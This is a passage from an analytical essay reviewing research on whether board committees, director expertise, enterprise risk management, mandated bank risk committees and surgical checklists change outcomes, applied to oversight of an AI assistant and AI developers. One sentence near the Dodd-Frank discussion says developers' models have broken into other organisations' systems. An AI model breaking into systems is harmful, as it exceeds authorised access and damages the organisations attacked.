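Comparing breaches at companies with stronger and weaker board oversight can mislead, partly because some companies detect more of their breaches than others. Suppose attackers break into a well-run company six times in a decade and it notices five of the break-ins, while they break into a careless company ten times and it notices four. The well-run company is safer but has more breaches on record. Nearly all the research uses breaches that companies reported or that journalists heard about, so better oversight can easily look like worse security.

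The other problem is reverse causation, because breaches lead companies to change their governance. The American Accounting Association's *Cybersecurity Breaches and the Role of Information Technology Governance* finds that companies that have had a breach are more likely to write technology oversight into the audit committee's charter. *Corporate Governance, Social Responsibility, and Data Breaches* reports that they are also more likely to replace the chief executive and the technology chief. A simple comparison will then find more breaches at companies whose governance looks strong.

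Comparing each company with its own past may avoid this problem but can create the opposite error. Suppose every company has a 2 per cent chance of a breach each year, and one company sets up a committee after nine years without a breach and a tenth year with one. Its breach rate was 10 per cent before the committee and will average 2 per cent afterwards. The committee appears to have cut breaches by four-fifths even if it does nothing, because the company created it just after an unlucky year.

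### Committees and reported breaches

Julia Higgs and colleagues published the best-known study of board technology committees in 2016, using breaches that US companies reported between 2005 and 2014. Companies with such a committee were more likely to report a breach. The pattern came mainly from young committees and weakened as committees became established. This may be because companies set up committees when they are already in trouble, because new committees uncover breaches that managers had missed, or because security improves as members learn. The study also found that share prices fell less after an outside attack at companies with a committee.

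*Do the Roles of the CEO and CFO Differ* (Haislip, Lim and Pinsker, 2017) covers S&P 1500 companies from 2005 to 2013, with 127 breaches in 9,633 company-years (one company observed for one year). Technology committees and chief executives with IT expertise were associated with more reported breaches, and finance chiefs with IT expertise with fewer. The researchers interpret the increase as better detection and the decrease as better prevention. Both interpretations may be right, but this reasoning lets almost any result count in favour of expertise, and data on reported breaches cannot separate detection from prevention. The result for technology committees also rests on very few cases, since only five of the 127 breaches (3.9 per cent) occurred at companies that had one.

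Frank's doctoral dissertation, *Board technology expertise and data breaches*, covers 70,606 company-years from 2004 to 2021 and 1,080 confirmed breaches. In ordinary regressions, most of the governance structures she tested were associated with more breaches, which she attributes to companies adopting them after an incident. She then used fixed effects to compare each company with itself over time, which removes lasting differences such as being in an industry that attracts hackers. In that analysis, cybersecurity committees were associated with significantly fewer breaches.

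This is the most encouraging result for committees, but it concerns those devoted to cybersecurity, which Equilar (2024) found at only 4 per cent of 100 large companies in 2023. Fixed effects also do not remove the error in the ten-year example, where a company acts just after its worst year. Frank attributes the results of the ordinary regressions to companies reacting to breaches, which is a reason to suspect that some of the later improvement would have happened anyway.

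### Directors with technical degrees

*Corporate Cybersecurity Governance*, a conference manuscript, tests directors' expertise instead of board committees. It covers 3,811 US companies from 2010 to 2021, with 428 cyberattacks in 22,106 company-years, and counts directors with an IT-related degree as experts. The share of such directors had no significant link with the total number of attacks or with malware. However, each standard deviation increase in that share was associated with 6 per cent fewer phishing incidents, 5.5 per cent fewer misconfiguration incidents and 7.5 per cent fewer unauthorised access incidents. The manuscript's plausible explanation is that these incidents exploit careless habits, which a vigilant culture can improve, while malware calls for technical defences.

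The averages in the manuscript suggest that the evidence is much thinner than the sample size implies. On average, 0.1 per cent of directors had such a degree. If boards with an expert typically have ten members and only one expert, then about one company-year in 100 had any expert, or roughly 220 out of 22,106. Phishing incidents averaged 0.003 per company-year, so at the average rate those 220 would have had about 0.7 incidents in total.

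If they had no incidents, an expert share of 0.1 would go with 0.003 fewer incidents, giving an estimated slope of −0.003 ÷ 0.1 = −0.03. The manuscript's simplest estimate is −0.028. The same calculation gives −0.02 for misconfiguration, against an estimate of −0.019, and −0.04 for unauthorised access, against −0.036. The main finding may therefore mean little more than that some 220 company-years passed without types of incident that would each have been expected less than once in that many company-years. Standard tests of statistical significance are unreliable when a group is so small and the event so rare.

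The manuscript also reports that companies add IT-educated directors after an attack and then have fewer attacks. This finding has the same weakness as Frank's result, since a company that has just had a breach would probably have fewer attacks the next year even without the new directors.

### European privacy law as an outside shock

*Across the Pond* (Klein, Manini and Shi, 2021) examines how US boards changed after the EU adopted a privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in 2016. The law gave companies a reason to change their boards that did not come from their own breaches. It applies to US companies with European users and allows fines of up to 4 per cent of worldwide revenue. In a sample of over 2,000 US companies, the share whose proxy statements discussed cyber risk rose from 10.7 per cent in the year before the law's passage to 23.1 per cent in the year after.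 The share that assigned the risk to the board or a committee rose from 8.9 to 17.3 per cent. Healthcare companies, which already had strict US data rules, changed less, so the law probably caused part of the change.

Companies whose boards changed more went on to have fewer reported attacks and breaches from 2017 to 2019. This held for most of the nine kinds of change that could be tested, including adding a director with cyber or IT knowledge. It is the best statistical evidence that board oversight helps. Better detection cannot explain the result, because it should have raised the number of recorded breaches. The analysis also controlled for company size and for breaches in 2015 and 2016, which reduces the chance that the result reflects companies reacting to a bad year.

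The selection problem remains, however. GDPR put pressure on every company, but boards still chose how quickly to respond. A board that reacted within a year may have had an energetic security chief who was improving the defences anyway. A second test, which used media stories about data security in place of breaches, gave mixed results. Adding experts to risk or technology committees was associated with fewer stories, but assigning cyber risk to the board was associated with more.

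The type of committee may matter as well. Assigning cybersecurity to a risk or technology committee was among the changes associated with fewer breaches. Assigning it to the audit committee became almost three times as common, but the researchers do not list it among those changes. According to NACD, 78 per cent of the large companies it reports on disclosed in 2025 that the audit committee oversees cybersecurity, up from 62 per cent in 2019. One expert director told Lowry and colleagues that audit committees spend 90 per cent of their time on financial numbers.

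### Security ratings and other measures

Frimpong, Schindlinger and Vadala describe a joint study by Diligent, which sells software to boards, and Bitsight, which sells security ratings. It compared the Bitsight ratings of 4,149 companies in seven countries, not their breach counts. Bitsight scores companies from 250 to 900 on what an outsider can observe of their defences, so a company can get a poor rating without having had a breach. The study reported better average ratings for companies with a specialised risk committee or an audit committee than for those with neither.

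That comparison is weak evidence. The researchers assumed, without checking, that the audit committee oversaw cybersecurity wherever there was no specialised committee, and that the full board did so wherever there was neither. They averaged the ratings in each group without adjusting for company size, industry or country. Stock exchange rules require nearly all listed US companies to have an audit committee, while Japanese law allows a different arrangement, so the group with neither committee probably differs from the others in nationality as well as governance. Both firms also profit if boards take more interest in cyber risk.

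Studies of other board features have produced contradictory results. Hsu and Wang's *Too Busy to Monitor?* found more reported incidents at companies whose directors, especially independent ones, also sat on many other boards. Lack of time is a sensible explanation, but well-connected directors also tend to sit on the boards of prominent companies, whose breaches make the news. Hsu and Wang had earlier found fewer breaches at companies with larger boards, whereas *Corporate Governance, Social Responsibility, and Data Breaches* found fewer at companies with smaller ones.

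Studies that use the SEC's new disclosures have not yet resolved these disagreements. Some, such as *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incident Disclosures* (2025), address a different question. Comparison groups are also becoming harder to find, because 96 per cent of the large companies in NACD's figures now have a committee in charge of cybersecurity. Researchers will have to compare good committees with bad ones, and the disclosures contain little information to distinguish them. PwC's *Unpacking the first wave of Form 10-K cyber disclosures* found that 33 per cent of companies stated how often the board receives updates and 8 per cent mentioned any training for directors.

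Breaches are also so rare that a modest benefit would take years to detect. In Frank's data, companies had about 1.5 breaches per 100 company-years. If a structure prevented a fifth of them, 1,000 companies with it would have 12 breaches a year, and 1,000 without it would have 15. Chance alone would typically shift that gap by about five in either direction. Even if companies adopted the structure at random, the total expected gap would take about 12 years to grow to twice the typical chance variation. Finding no effect therefore does not show that oversight is useless.

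The thesis *Widely publicized events and the demand for director skills* shows that after the breaches at Target and Equifax, other companies sought more directors with IT skills, although their own risk had not changed. Because these companies were reacting to breaches elsewhere, their later breach records would be a fairer test of whether such directors help.

### Hospitals that bought security without using it well

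Corey Angst and colleagues (2017) studied security technology rather than board oversight, using data on more than 5,000 US hospitals and 938 breaches between 2005 and 2013. Contrary to their expectation, investing in more technology did not by itself reduce breaches. The technology worked better at hospitals they classified as substantive adopters, where security became part of everyday routines, than at those they classified as symbolic adopters, and the benefit took time to appear.

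A statistical model, rather than direct observation, sorted the hospitals into two groups by how their likelihood of a breach changed over time. Hospitals in the symbolic group were typically smaller and older, and were more often for-profit and less often affiliated with a university. Some of them may have wanted to use the technology properly but lacked the staff, like the charity leader whose strategic plan proved unrealistic.

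*Corporate Cybersecurity Governance* found that directors with IT degrees were not associated with higher IT spending, but that their apparent benefit was larger at companies with enough money for IT. Authority within the organisation may matter too. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) cites research finding that universities that made IT decisions centrally had fewer breaches than those that left them to departments.

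### The four signs, applied to cybersecurity

Together, the breach studies give modest support to the view that specialised oversight helps, and very little to the view that having any committee is enough. Of the four signs of substantive adoption, boards have done best on the one that is easiest to display. Almost every large company can name a committee and an executive who reports to it. This shows that someone could object, but not that anyone on the committee would know when an objection is needed.

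There is less evidence of changed decisions. The independent review that one director insisted on is a clear example, but it is a single case from an interview, and that director had both the knowledge to see the gap and a board seat from which to press the point. Companies do spend more than $200 billion a year on cybersecurity, but a non-expert director told Lowry and colleagues that companies will spend almost anything to "check the box" without knowing how much risk they have removed. The hospital results suggest that this director was right to worry.

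The measured outcome is the hardest sign to establish, but drills can substitute for it, as they can with the AI assistant. The insurer could hire testers to attack its systems ten times a year without warning the security team, and report to the board how many attempts succeeded and how long staff took to notice. The testers should report directly to the committee so that the CISO cannot soften the results.

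Expertise is probably the easiest thing to add. The insurer doesn't need to give up a board seat, because a committee can retain its own adviser to attend every briefing and ask follow-up questions. Experts in the field study warned that boards without expertise also struggle to judge consultants. But even a director who cannot follow the technical argument could notice if the adviser never contradicted the CISO, which would be a bad sign.

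## Does enterprise risk management change results?

Cybersecurity usually reaches directors as one entry in a risk register, alongside lawsuits, storm damage and, increasingly, AI. The register is part of enterprise risk management (ERM), the system a company uses to manage all its risks together. In 2026 Canada's financial regulator advised banks and insurers to add AI to that system. This makes sense if ERM works. Researchers have studied whether it does since the early 2000s, mostly at insurers and banks, whose business is taking risks and which publish detailed accounts.

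### How ERM spread

In 2004 COSO, a committee of American accounting and auditing associations, published an ERM framework. It describes ERM as a process that gives "reasonable assurance" that a company will achieve its objectives. That year the New York Stock Exchange began requiring audit committees to discuss how their companies assess and manage risk. In 2005 the credit rating agency Standard & Poor's (S&P) announced that risk management would become a separate part of its analysis of insurers. *Evidence of the Value of Enterprise Risk Management* (Hoyt and Liebenberg, 2015) reports that S&P cited the German reinsurer Munich Re's "robust enterprise risk management framework" when it raised the company's rating in December 2006. A better rating lets an insurer borrow more cheaply and charge higher premiums, so insurers had a reason to adopt ERM even if it improved none of their decisions.

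The 2008 financial crisis produced two opposite diagnoses. Some risk professionals blamed companies for not having adopted ERM, as Eckles, Hoyt and Miller (2011) note in *The Impact of Enterprise Risk Management on the Marginal Cost* of reducing risk. Others blamed ERM itself, because it had already begun to replace older methods at the large institutions where the crisis started, according to McShane, Nair and Rustambekov (2010), in *Does Enterprise Risk Management Increase Firm Value?*

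Regulators responded by asking for more enterprise risk management (ERM). From 2010 the SEC required listed companies to describe the board's role in overseeing risk. The Dodd-Frank Act of the same year required risk committees at large banks, and since 2015 larger US insurers have had to report to their regulators on how they manage their risks. This sort of coercive pressure predates the crisis. In a 2003 survey of Canadian companies, which Eckles and colleagues cite, 37 per cent gave compliance with Toronto Stock Exchange guidelines as a reason for adopting ERM.

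### How researchers detect it

Companies don't have to declare whether they practise ERM, and those that say they do may mean different things by it. Researchers have therefore relied on indirect signs.

| Sign of ERM | Why researchers use it | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Appointment of a chief risk officer | It is public and has a date | The title may come with no authority, and some companies practise ERM without it |
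| Words in filings and news reports | They are available for every listed company | They pick out companies that talk about ERM |
| A rating agency's score | An outsider judges quality, not just presence | Few companies have one, and a good score can itself raise a company's value |
| A maturity score from a questionnaire | It distinguishes thorough programmes from thin ones | It depends on the company's own answers |
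| A survey of executives | It covers private companies and internal practices | The same person reports the practice and its benefits |

Yes-or-no measures of ERM adoption tend to hide whatever effect ERM has. Suppose it cut losses by 20 per cent at companies that took it seriously and had no effect at the rest. If half the adopters took it seriously, a study that counted them all alike would find an average cut of 10 per cent, and a small sample might show no effect.

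### Are insurers with ERM worth more?

Most researchers have asked whether ERM makes a company more valuable, because share prices are easy to observe. Their usual measure is Tobin's Q:

Q = (market value of the shares + book value of the liabilities) ÷ book value of the assets

A Q above 1 means that investors think the company is worth more than its books show.

In *The Value of Enterprise Risk Management* (2011), Hoyt and Liebenberg searched the filings and press coverage of 117 listed US insurers and found 23 that had adopted ERM between 1998 and 2005. After they controlled for factors such as size, debt and profitability, the adopters' Tobin's Q was roughly 20 per cent higher than that of the other insurers. An earlier version by Hoyt (2008) put the difference at about 17 per cent.

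A 20 per cent rise in Q implies a much larger rise in the value of an insurer's shares. An insurer with $100 million of assets, $75 million of liabilities and shares worth $25 million has a Q of 1. The typical insurer in the sample also had liabilities of about three times the value of its shares. Raising Q to 1.2 would add $20 million, all of it to the value of the shares, which would rise by 80 per cent. A management framework is unlikely to have caused a rise that large alone.

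Insurers that adopted enterprise risk management (ERM) were larger than the others, and institutional investors owned more of their shares. Hoyt and Liebenberg tried to correct for such differences by also estimating how likely each insurer was to adopt ERM. But that works only if the data include the real reasons for adopting it. For example, an unusually able chief executive might both set up ERM and raise the share price, and the data don't measure ability.

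If ERM were worth so much, investors should also have bid up the shares of companies that announced it. Mark Beasley, Don Pagach and Richard Warr studied 120 announcements of senior risk appointments from 1992 to 2003 and found no significant reaction on average. Pagach and Warr then compared the performance of 106 companies before and after they hired a chief risk officer. Earnings became steadier at some of them, but many other financial measures changed little. Pagach and Warr acknowledged that their tests may have been too weak to detect a real benefit. They found some evidence of lower risk among companies whose share prices rose when the appointment was announced. Investors may sometimes be able to recognise a serious appointment, although Westphal and Zajac's work on share buybacks gives reason to doubt that they usually can.

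McShane and colleagues could study the quality of risk management because S&P had rated it at 82 listed insurers in April 2008. They compared the insurers' Q at the end of that year. This was a demanding test because S&P expected insurers with the top two ratings to lose less than others "especially in extremely adverse times", and the worst of the financial crisis came a few months after the ratings.

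| S&P rating | Insurers | Q compared with the middle rating, after adjustment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | 6 | 0.138 lower |
| Adequate | 45 | 0.094 lower |
| Adequate with a positive trend | 12 | (baseline) |
| Strong | 14 | No difference |
| Excellent | 5 | 0.057 lower, which could be chance |

To reach the middle rating, insurers needed strong control of their separate risks. To rise above it, they also had to manage those risks together, which distinguishes ERM from older methods. Investors seem to have rewarded strong control of separate risks but paid nothing extra for integration. However, the top two groups had only 19 insurers, so the study could easily have missed a modest gain from integration.

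### How integration could reduce risk

Eckles and colleagues explain why integration might be worthwhile. This example applies their model to invented figures. An insurer's legal department has a 60 per cent chance of losing $20 million in a year. Its underwriting department has a 40 per cent chance of losing $30 million and a 20 per cent chance of losing $60 million. At a fair price, cover against any one of these losses costs $12 million.

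If each department has $12 million to spend, the lawyers cover their $20 million loss and the underwriters cover the $60 million one. The company still has a 40 per cent chance of losing $30 million. If one person decides for the whole company, the same $24 million can cover both underwriting losses, and the worst remaining loss is $20 million. The standard deviation of the yearly loss falls from $14.7 million to $9.8 million.

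Consistent with this reasoning, Eckles and colleagues found that after insurers adopted ERM, their share prices became less volatile and their profit rose relative to volatility. The fall in volatility grew larger over time, which fits a programme that takes years to build. However, another Pagach and Warr study, cited by McShane and colleagues, found that companies with volatile earnings and poor share performance are more likely to have a chief risk officer. Some of those companies would have become less volatile anyway, just as a company that sets up a cybersecurity committee after an unlucky year will probably have fewer breaches the next.

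The same reasoning can also lead a company to take more risk, so a board that adopts ERM has not necessarily decided to be more cautious. McShane and colleagues explain that a company using ERM should shed the risks it is bad at judging and take more of those it judges well, which may raise its total risk.

Neel and Xu's *Does Enterprise Risk Management Bolster Investor Confidence?* (2025) comes closer to measuring decisions. When a company overstates its profits, competitors may invest too much because the industry looks more lucrative than it is. Neel and Xu matched S&P 500 companies that had adopted ERM with similar companies that had not, and compared them during such periods. Relative to the non-adopters, adopters reduced their overinvestment by 0.8 per cent of assets, and their probability of misstating their own accounts fell by 5.7 percentage points. This is some of the better evidence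 that ERM can change what companies do, although matching removes only the differences that researchers can observe.

### Which parts of ERM seem to matter

*The Valuation Implications of Enterprise Risk Management Maturity* (Farrell and Gallagher, 2015) used companies' scores on a questionnaire run by the Risk and Insurance Management Society, a professional association. The scores covered many industries and dated from 2006 to 2011. Companies with mature programmes had a Tobin's Q (market value relative to the replacement cost of assets) about 25 per cent higher. The parts of the score most strongly associated with a higher Q were the involvement of senior executives and the spread of attention to risk into everyday work and strategy.

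Companies answer the questionnaire themselves, and managers at a successful company may well describe its culture generously. The figure, like Hoyt and Liebenberg's, is also implausibly large for the effect of a management practice.

The risk manager's place in the hierarchy may also matter. A 2015 article by Martin Grace and three colleagues, which won the American Risk and Insurance Association's *2025 Robert I. Mehr Award* (2025), examined which parts of ERM add value. They found better operating performance at companies with a dedicated risk manager and with models that estimate how much capital the company needs to survive bad outcomes. Companies whose risk manager reported to the board or the chief executive were also more valuable.

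Beasley, Branson and Pagach (2015), in *An analysis of the maturity and strategic impact of investments in ERM*, surveyed executives and received 645 responses. ERM programmes were more mature where the board had assigned risk to a committee, received a report on the main risks at least once a year and, when setting strategy, had said how much risk it would accept. Executives were also more likely to consider ERM strategically important where the company linked risk management to their pay.

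Beasley and colleagues conclude that many boards have moved beyond symbolic adoption. That reading is generous because the finding is partly circular. A formal committee and a yearly report are part of what most people mean by a mature programme. Their comparison of 218 financial companies with 427 others is more informative. Fewer of these board and management practices were associated with maturity at the financial companies. Financial regulators push companies to have such practices, which may be why the practices are a weaker sign of maturity at a bank than at a manufacturer.

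### Banks with powerful risk officers

Banks offer a better test than most companies because their risk of severe losses is easier to measure. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed US bank holding companies, which owned 78 per cent of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. They combined six facts about each bank into an index of how strong and independent its risk management was:

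- whether it had a chief risk officer or equivalent;
- whether that person was an executive officer;
- whether he or she was among the five highest-paid executives;
- how his or her pay compared with the chief executive's;
- whether any independent director on the risk committee had worked in finance;
- whether the committee met more often than the average for all the banks.

Only the first item concerns whether the position exists. The rest concern authority, experience and effort, and many banks did poorly on them. In 69 per cent of cases (each case is one bank in one year), no independent director on the risk committee had worked in finance. The chief risk officer was among the five best-paid executives in about a fifth of cases.

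Ellul and Yerramilli then measured tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5 per cent of trading days in the year, about 13 days. The typical fall was 4.7 per cent. Banks one standard deviation higher on the index had tail risk between 5 and 13 per cent lower the following year, which would reduce the typical fall to between 4.4 and 4.1 per cent. The larger estimate comes from comparing each bank with its own past. Banks that scored well before the crisis also had fewer bad loans and higher profits in 2007 and 2008.

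A strong risk function may have restrained the traders, or a cautious bank may have chosen both low risks and a strong risk function. Ellul and Yerramilli think that both happen and that separating them is very difficult. Part of their evidence favours the second explanation, that a bank's character influences both. Banks with heavy losses during the Russian crisis of 1998 had weaker risk functions than other banks over the next decade, and they did not strengthen them faster. They should have done so if banks had fixed the weaknesses that the crisis exposed.

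A chief risk officer with authority may also use it to take more risk. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), by Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin, covers the 157 largest US banks from 1995 to 2010. Banks that appointed a chief risk officer later held more of the newest and riskiest derivatives (contracts whose value depends on other assets), but not more of the older and safer ones.

Pernell told the University of Toronto that risk managers lost influence during the prosperous 1990s and regained it by promising executives higher returns for the risk taken, rather than simply less risk. She also suspects that other managers became less careful once somebody else was responsible for risk. The university's article cites JPMorgan, which promoted a chief risk officer in 2002 and whose credit derivatives had grown more than twentyfold by 2008. That example proves little, because the whole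 credit derivatives market boomed in those years, and banks may have hired risk officers because they already planned to expand in derivatives. Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012) points out that JPMorgan lost $6 billion on a flawed trading strategy in 2012 while it had both a chief risk officer and a board risk committee.

### When the law required a committee

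All these studies have a selection problem, because the companies chose whether to adopt the structure. A legal mandate eases this problem. If Congress requires banks to have a risk committee, researchers can see whether the banks that had chosen not to have one become safer.

The Dodd-Frank Act did roughly this. Listed banks with at least $10 billion of assets had to have a risk committee by July 2015, and under the Federal Reserve's rules those with at least $50 billion also needed a chief risk officer. Congress raised the threshold for committees to $50 billion in 2018. The committee had to be separate from other committees, have an independent chair, meet at least quarterly and include an expert in risk management.

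Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, compared banks that the law forced to change with banks that already complied when it passed. They looked at the difference between two differences:

effect = (change in risk at the forced banks) − (change in risk at the banks that already complied)

The subtraction matters because the Act also brought in stress tests and limits on trading, and the crisis was ending, so risk was falling everywhere. If the volatility of the share price fell by 1.5 points at the forced banks and by 1.2 points at the others, the estimated effect of the new committee would be a fall of 0.3 points. (These figures are invented.)

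Risk fell both at banks that already had committees and at those that did not. It fell slightly more at the banks that already had them, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. A comparison of banks on either side of the $10 billion line, limited to those with assets between $3 billion and $17 billion, also showed no effect. Volatility at banks that had to appoint a chief risk officer was 23 per cent higher than the comparison predicted, but this result disappeared when the crisis years of 2008 and 2009 were left out.

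The published version extends the data to 2018. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023), a summary by the researchers, reports 120 variations of the test. Risk was significantly lower in 3 per cent of them, significantly higher in 14 per cent and not significantly different in the other 83 per cent. At the usual significance level, chance alone would produce a significantly lower result in about 2.5 per cent.

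The 2019 study is less conclusive than the term "natural experiment" suggests. Of the 52 banks in its main comparison, the law forced only 14 to create a committee. Only four banks had to appoint a chief risk officer. Risk had also risen more during the crisis at the banks that already complied, so it had more room to fall afterwards, which could hide a benefit at the banks forced to change. Leaving out the crisis years didn't reveal a benefit for volatility, but with 14 banks only a large effect would be easy to detect.

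The researchers also couldn't tell from public documents whether committee members understood risk management, as the law required. They could check only whether the committee was separate, had an independent chair and met every quarter.

The average bank's proxy statement used the word "risk" about 170 times in 2005 and 322 times in 2015. *Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (2023), from Drexel University's LeBow College of Business, found that the mandate didn't explain the increase.

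### Banks that chose a committee for themselves

The null result may concern the banks with least to gain from a committee. Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2022) point out that many large and complex banks set one up before the law required it. A small bank with simple business may have managed well without a committee, so forcing it to add one would change little.

Their published article, *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, confirms that risk did not fall at the forced banks. Risk was lower at banks that had chosen to have a committee, especially if its members had more expertise in risk. Interviews with the chairs of 14 committees suggested that the committees monitored managers and did not just approve their proposals. But chairs have a reason to describe their work this way. Three of the four researchers also have ties to the industry. One chairs a bank's board, another consults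 for financial institutions, and the third has worked in banking as a governance consultant and expert witness.

Hines and Peters (2015), in *Voluntary risk management committee formation*, studied financial institutions that chose to set up risk management committees and found no consistent improvement in risk or profit. They concluded that the committees mainly helped the institutions look responsible.

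### Authority counts for more than adoption

Studies that record only whether a company has a risk officer or committee mostly find little effect, while those that record rank, reporting lines, expertise or executives' involvement find more. This fits the evidence from cybersecurity, where directors without expertise carried out the recommended practices but gained no independent check from them. One would also expect this pattern if many companies adopt risk management only symbolically.

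But the pattern is only suggestive, because no researcher has tested it by giving a powerful risk officer to half of a group of similar companies. A bank that pays its risk officer well probably values caution already, and a law can more easily make a company appoint a risk officer than respect one. McShane and colleagues found no extra value in the most sophisticated programmes, and Pernell and colleagues' results suggest that authority helps only if the person who has it wants to limit risk.

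For the insurer with the AI assistant, the chief risk officer's authority and independence therefore matter more than whether AI appears in the ERM framework. Adding AI to the risk register will probably change little if the head of customer service can overrule the chief risk officer about a launch. It may change the decision if the chief risk officer can delay the launch, has a bonus that doesn't depend on it and can go directly to the board.

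The White House Accord asks its six signatories for an independent board committee but, unlike Dodd-Frank, does not require quarterly meetings or a member with relevant expertise. Dodd-Frank's more detailed requirements produced no measurable reduction in risk at the banks forced to comply. The committees at AI developers could still do better, because developers' models have already broken into other organisations' systems, which gives the committees specific failures to examine.

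### Whose losses the studies count

Even the most favourable studies measure only benefits to the company. Tobin's Q rises when investors expect higher profits, so a company that saved money by dropping a precaution that protected only outsiders could have a higher Q. Volatility rises with good surprises as well as bad ones. Neither measure would reflect harm to outsiders unless it also cost the company money.

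Bank tail risk is closer to public harm, because a failing bank can damage others. But it too measures shareholders' losses, which a government rescue can keep smaller than the public's. Ellul and Yerramilli found higher tail risk at the very largest banks and suggest that these banks expected a bailout.

Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse both had risk committees under Dodd-Frank before they collapsed in 2023. Wishnick's *The Federal Reserve's Risk Committee Regime* describes how Silicon Valley Bank's committee tolerated breaches of internal risk limits. Credit Suisse's US committee allowed lending to one wealthy person's investment firm that lost the bank $5.5 billion. The US deposit insurance fund lost $16.1 billion on Silicon Valley Bank, and the Swiss government guaranteed up to $9 billion of losses in the sale of Credit Suisse. Those costs fell largely on people who had no say in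 the banks' risks.

Wishnick, a law professor, argues that the committees kept serving shareholders because the Federal Reserve never told them to do otherwise. Shareholders of a large bank rationally want more risk than is good for everyone else because outsiders bear part of the worst losses, as they would in an AI catastrophe.

Catastrophes are also rare, which makes it even harder to measure whether risk management prevents them. Ellul and Yerramilli's sample of 72 banks over 16 years contains at most about 1,150 bank-years. If each bank had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster each year, the whole sample would contain about one disaster. A risk function that halved that chance would be a great success, but researchers could not detect the effect in the data.

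Wishnick's remedies are meant to change what committees try to achieve. The Federal Reserve could write the public interest into their charters, change how their members are paid and take action against individual directors who knowingly ignore breaches of risk limits. He acknowledges that stricter liability could make directors harder to recruit and managers less willing to share information with them. An AI developer could adopt the first two remedies without waiting for a regulator, for example by paying safety committee members a fixed fee instead of shares. A member who owned no shares would lose nothing personally by voting to delay a profitable model.

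## When checklists, audits and self-regulation change behaviour

A safety committee depends on other people to carry out its rules, which in most companies means filling in forms, hiring outside auditors and following standards their industry has set for itself. Researchers have tested all of these methods, often with better data than they have for committees, because hospitals and chemical plants record deaths, accidents and pollution. New York City also requires audits of one kind of AI, the software employers use to choose staff.

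### The surgical checklist

In 2008 the World Health Organization published a 19-item checklist for operating theatres. The surgical team goes through it before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. They check aloud, for example, whether they have the right patient and whether the patient has had antibiotics, and they introduce themselves by name.

*Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, describes two ways a surgical checklist might save lives. It can remind a team to give antibiotics on time, so fewer wounds become infected. It also gets staff to speak to one another, which may make it easier for them to point out a mistake and so prevent errors that aren't on the list.

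Alex Haynes and colleagues tested the surgical checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries and published the results in 2009. After the hospitals introduced it, major complications fell by more than a third and deaths by nearly half, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World*. Thousands of operating theatres have since adopted it.

Ontario then made checklists mandatory in its hospitals. *Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with the three months after.

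| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hospitals | 8, in eight countries | 101, in Ontario |
| Operations before and after | About 3,700 and 4,000 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Patients with complications | 11.0% before, 7.0% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |
| Patients who died | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, 0.65% after |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. If deaths had fallen there by the same proportion as in the eight hospitals, the checklist would have prevented about 350 deaths in three months. The fall that Urbach and colleagues observed amounts to about 64 deaths. Their data are compatible with anything from a fifth fewer deaths to 3 per cent more. The checklist may therefore have helped a little, but it almost certainly did not halve deaths.

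### Why Ontario's results were worse

Ontario's hospitals reported that their staff used the checklist almost every time. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* reports that Lucian Leape, a patient safety researcher at Harvard, doubted this in an editorial published with the study. A nurse can tick all 19 boxes while the surgeon is still washing their hands, in which case the hospital's records would show full compliance but the patient's care would be unchanged.

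If Leape is right, the benefit comes from the conversation rather than the form. Patient Safety Solutions points out that patients in the eight hospitals did better even though staff often skipped items, and describes a debate over whether the checklist or a change in culture caused the improvement. Julia Neily and colleagues (2010) studied 108 American veterans' hospitals as a programme to train surgical teams to hold briefings and challenge one another was being introduced. Deaths fell by 18 per cent at the 74 hospitals that had trained their teams and by 7 per cent at the 34 that had not yet. But the trained hospitals had started with a slightly higher death rate, so they had more room to improve.

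The first study may also have exaggerated the benefit. Haynes and colleagues had no comparison group, so they could not rule out that the hospitals were already improving, or that staff took more care because researchers were watching. Most of the later evidence is no stronger. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a review of 13 studies, reports that none of them chose its patients at random. The Ontario study was also a before-and-after comparison. Its size makes a chance result less likely, but three months may be too short for teams to change how they communicate. Ontario's patients were also at much lower risk to begin with.

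Arvid Haugen and colleagues (2015) ran a better test at two Norwegian hospitals. They randomised the order in which five surgical specialties started using the checklist, which made it easier to separate the checklist's effect from any general improvement at the hospitals. Complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 per cent. Deaths fell from 1.6 to 1.0 per cent, which could be due to chance. Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a national safety programme, and surgical deaths there fell by more than a third in relative terms, but it is not known how much of that was due to the checklist.

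The best-fitting explanation is that the checklist helps teams that use it as intended, but Ontario's mandate ensured only that hospitals recorded using it. Urbach and colleagues did not observe operations, so their study cannot show whether this is correct.

The insurer's form for approving new uses of AI has the same weakness, and few of its questions are backed by evidence that the steps they ask about work. The surgical checklist reminded surgeons to give timely antibiotics, which they already knew prevent infections. The insurer can still make box-ticking harder by asking for proof. For example, instead of offering a box for "security risks considered", the form could require staff to ask the assistant for another customer's record and attach its refusal.

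### New York's compulsory audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 has applied since July 2023 to software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. Mayuga (2025), the city commissioner responsible for enforcing the law, told a council committee that an employer may not use such a tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. The employer must hire an independent auditor, publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

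The audit's main figure is the impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the group selected most often

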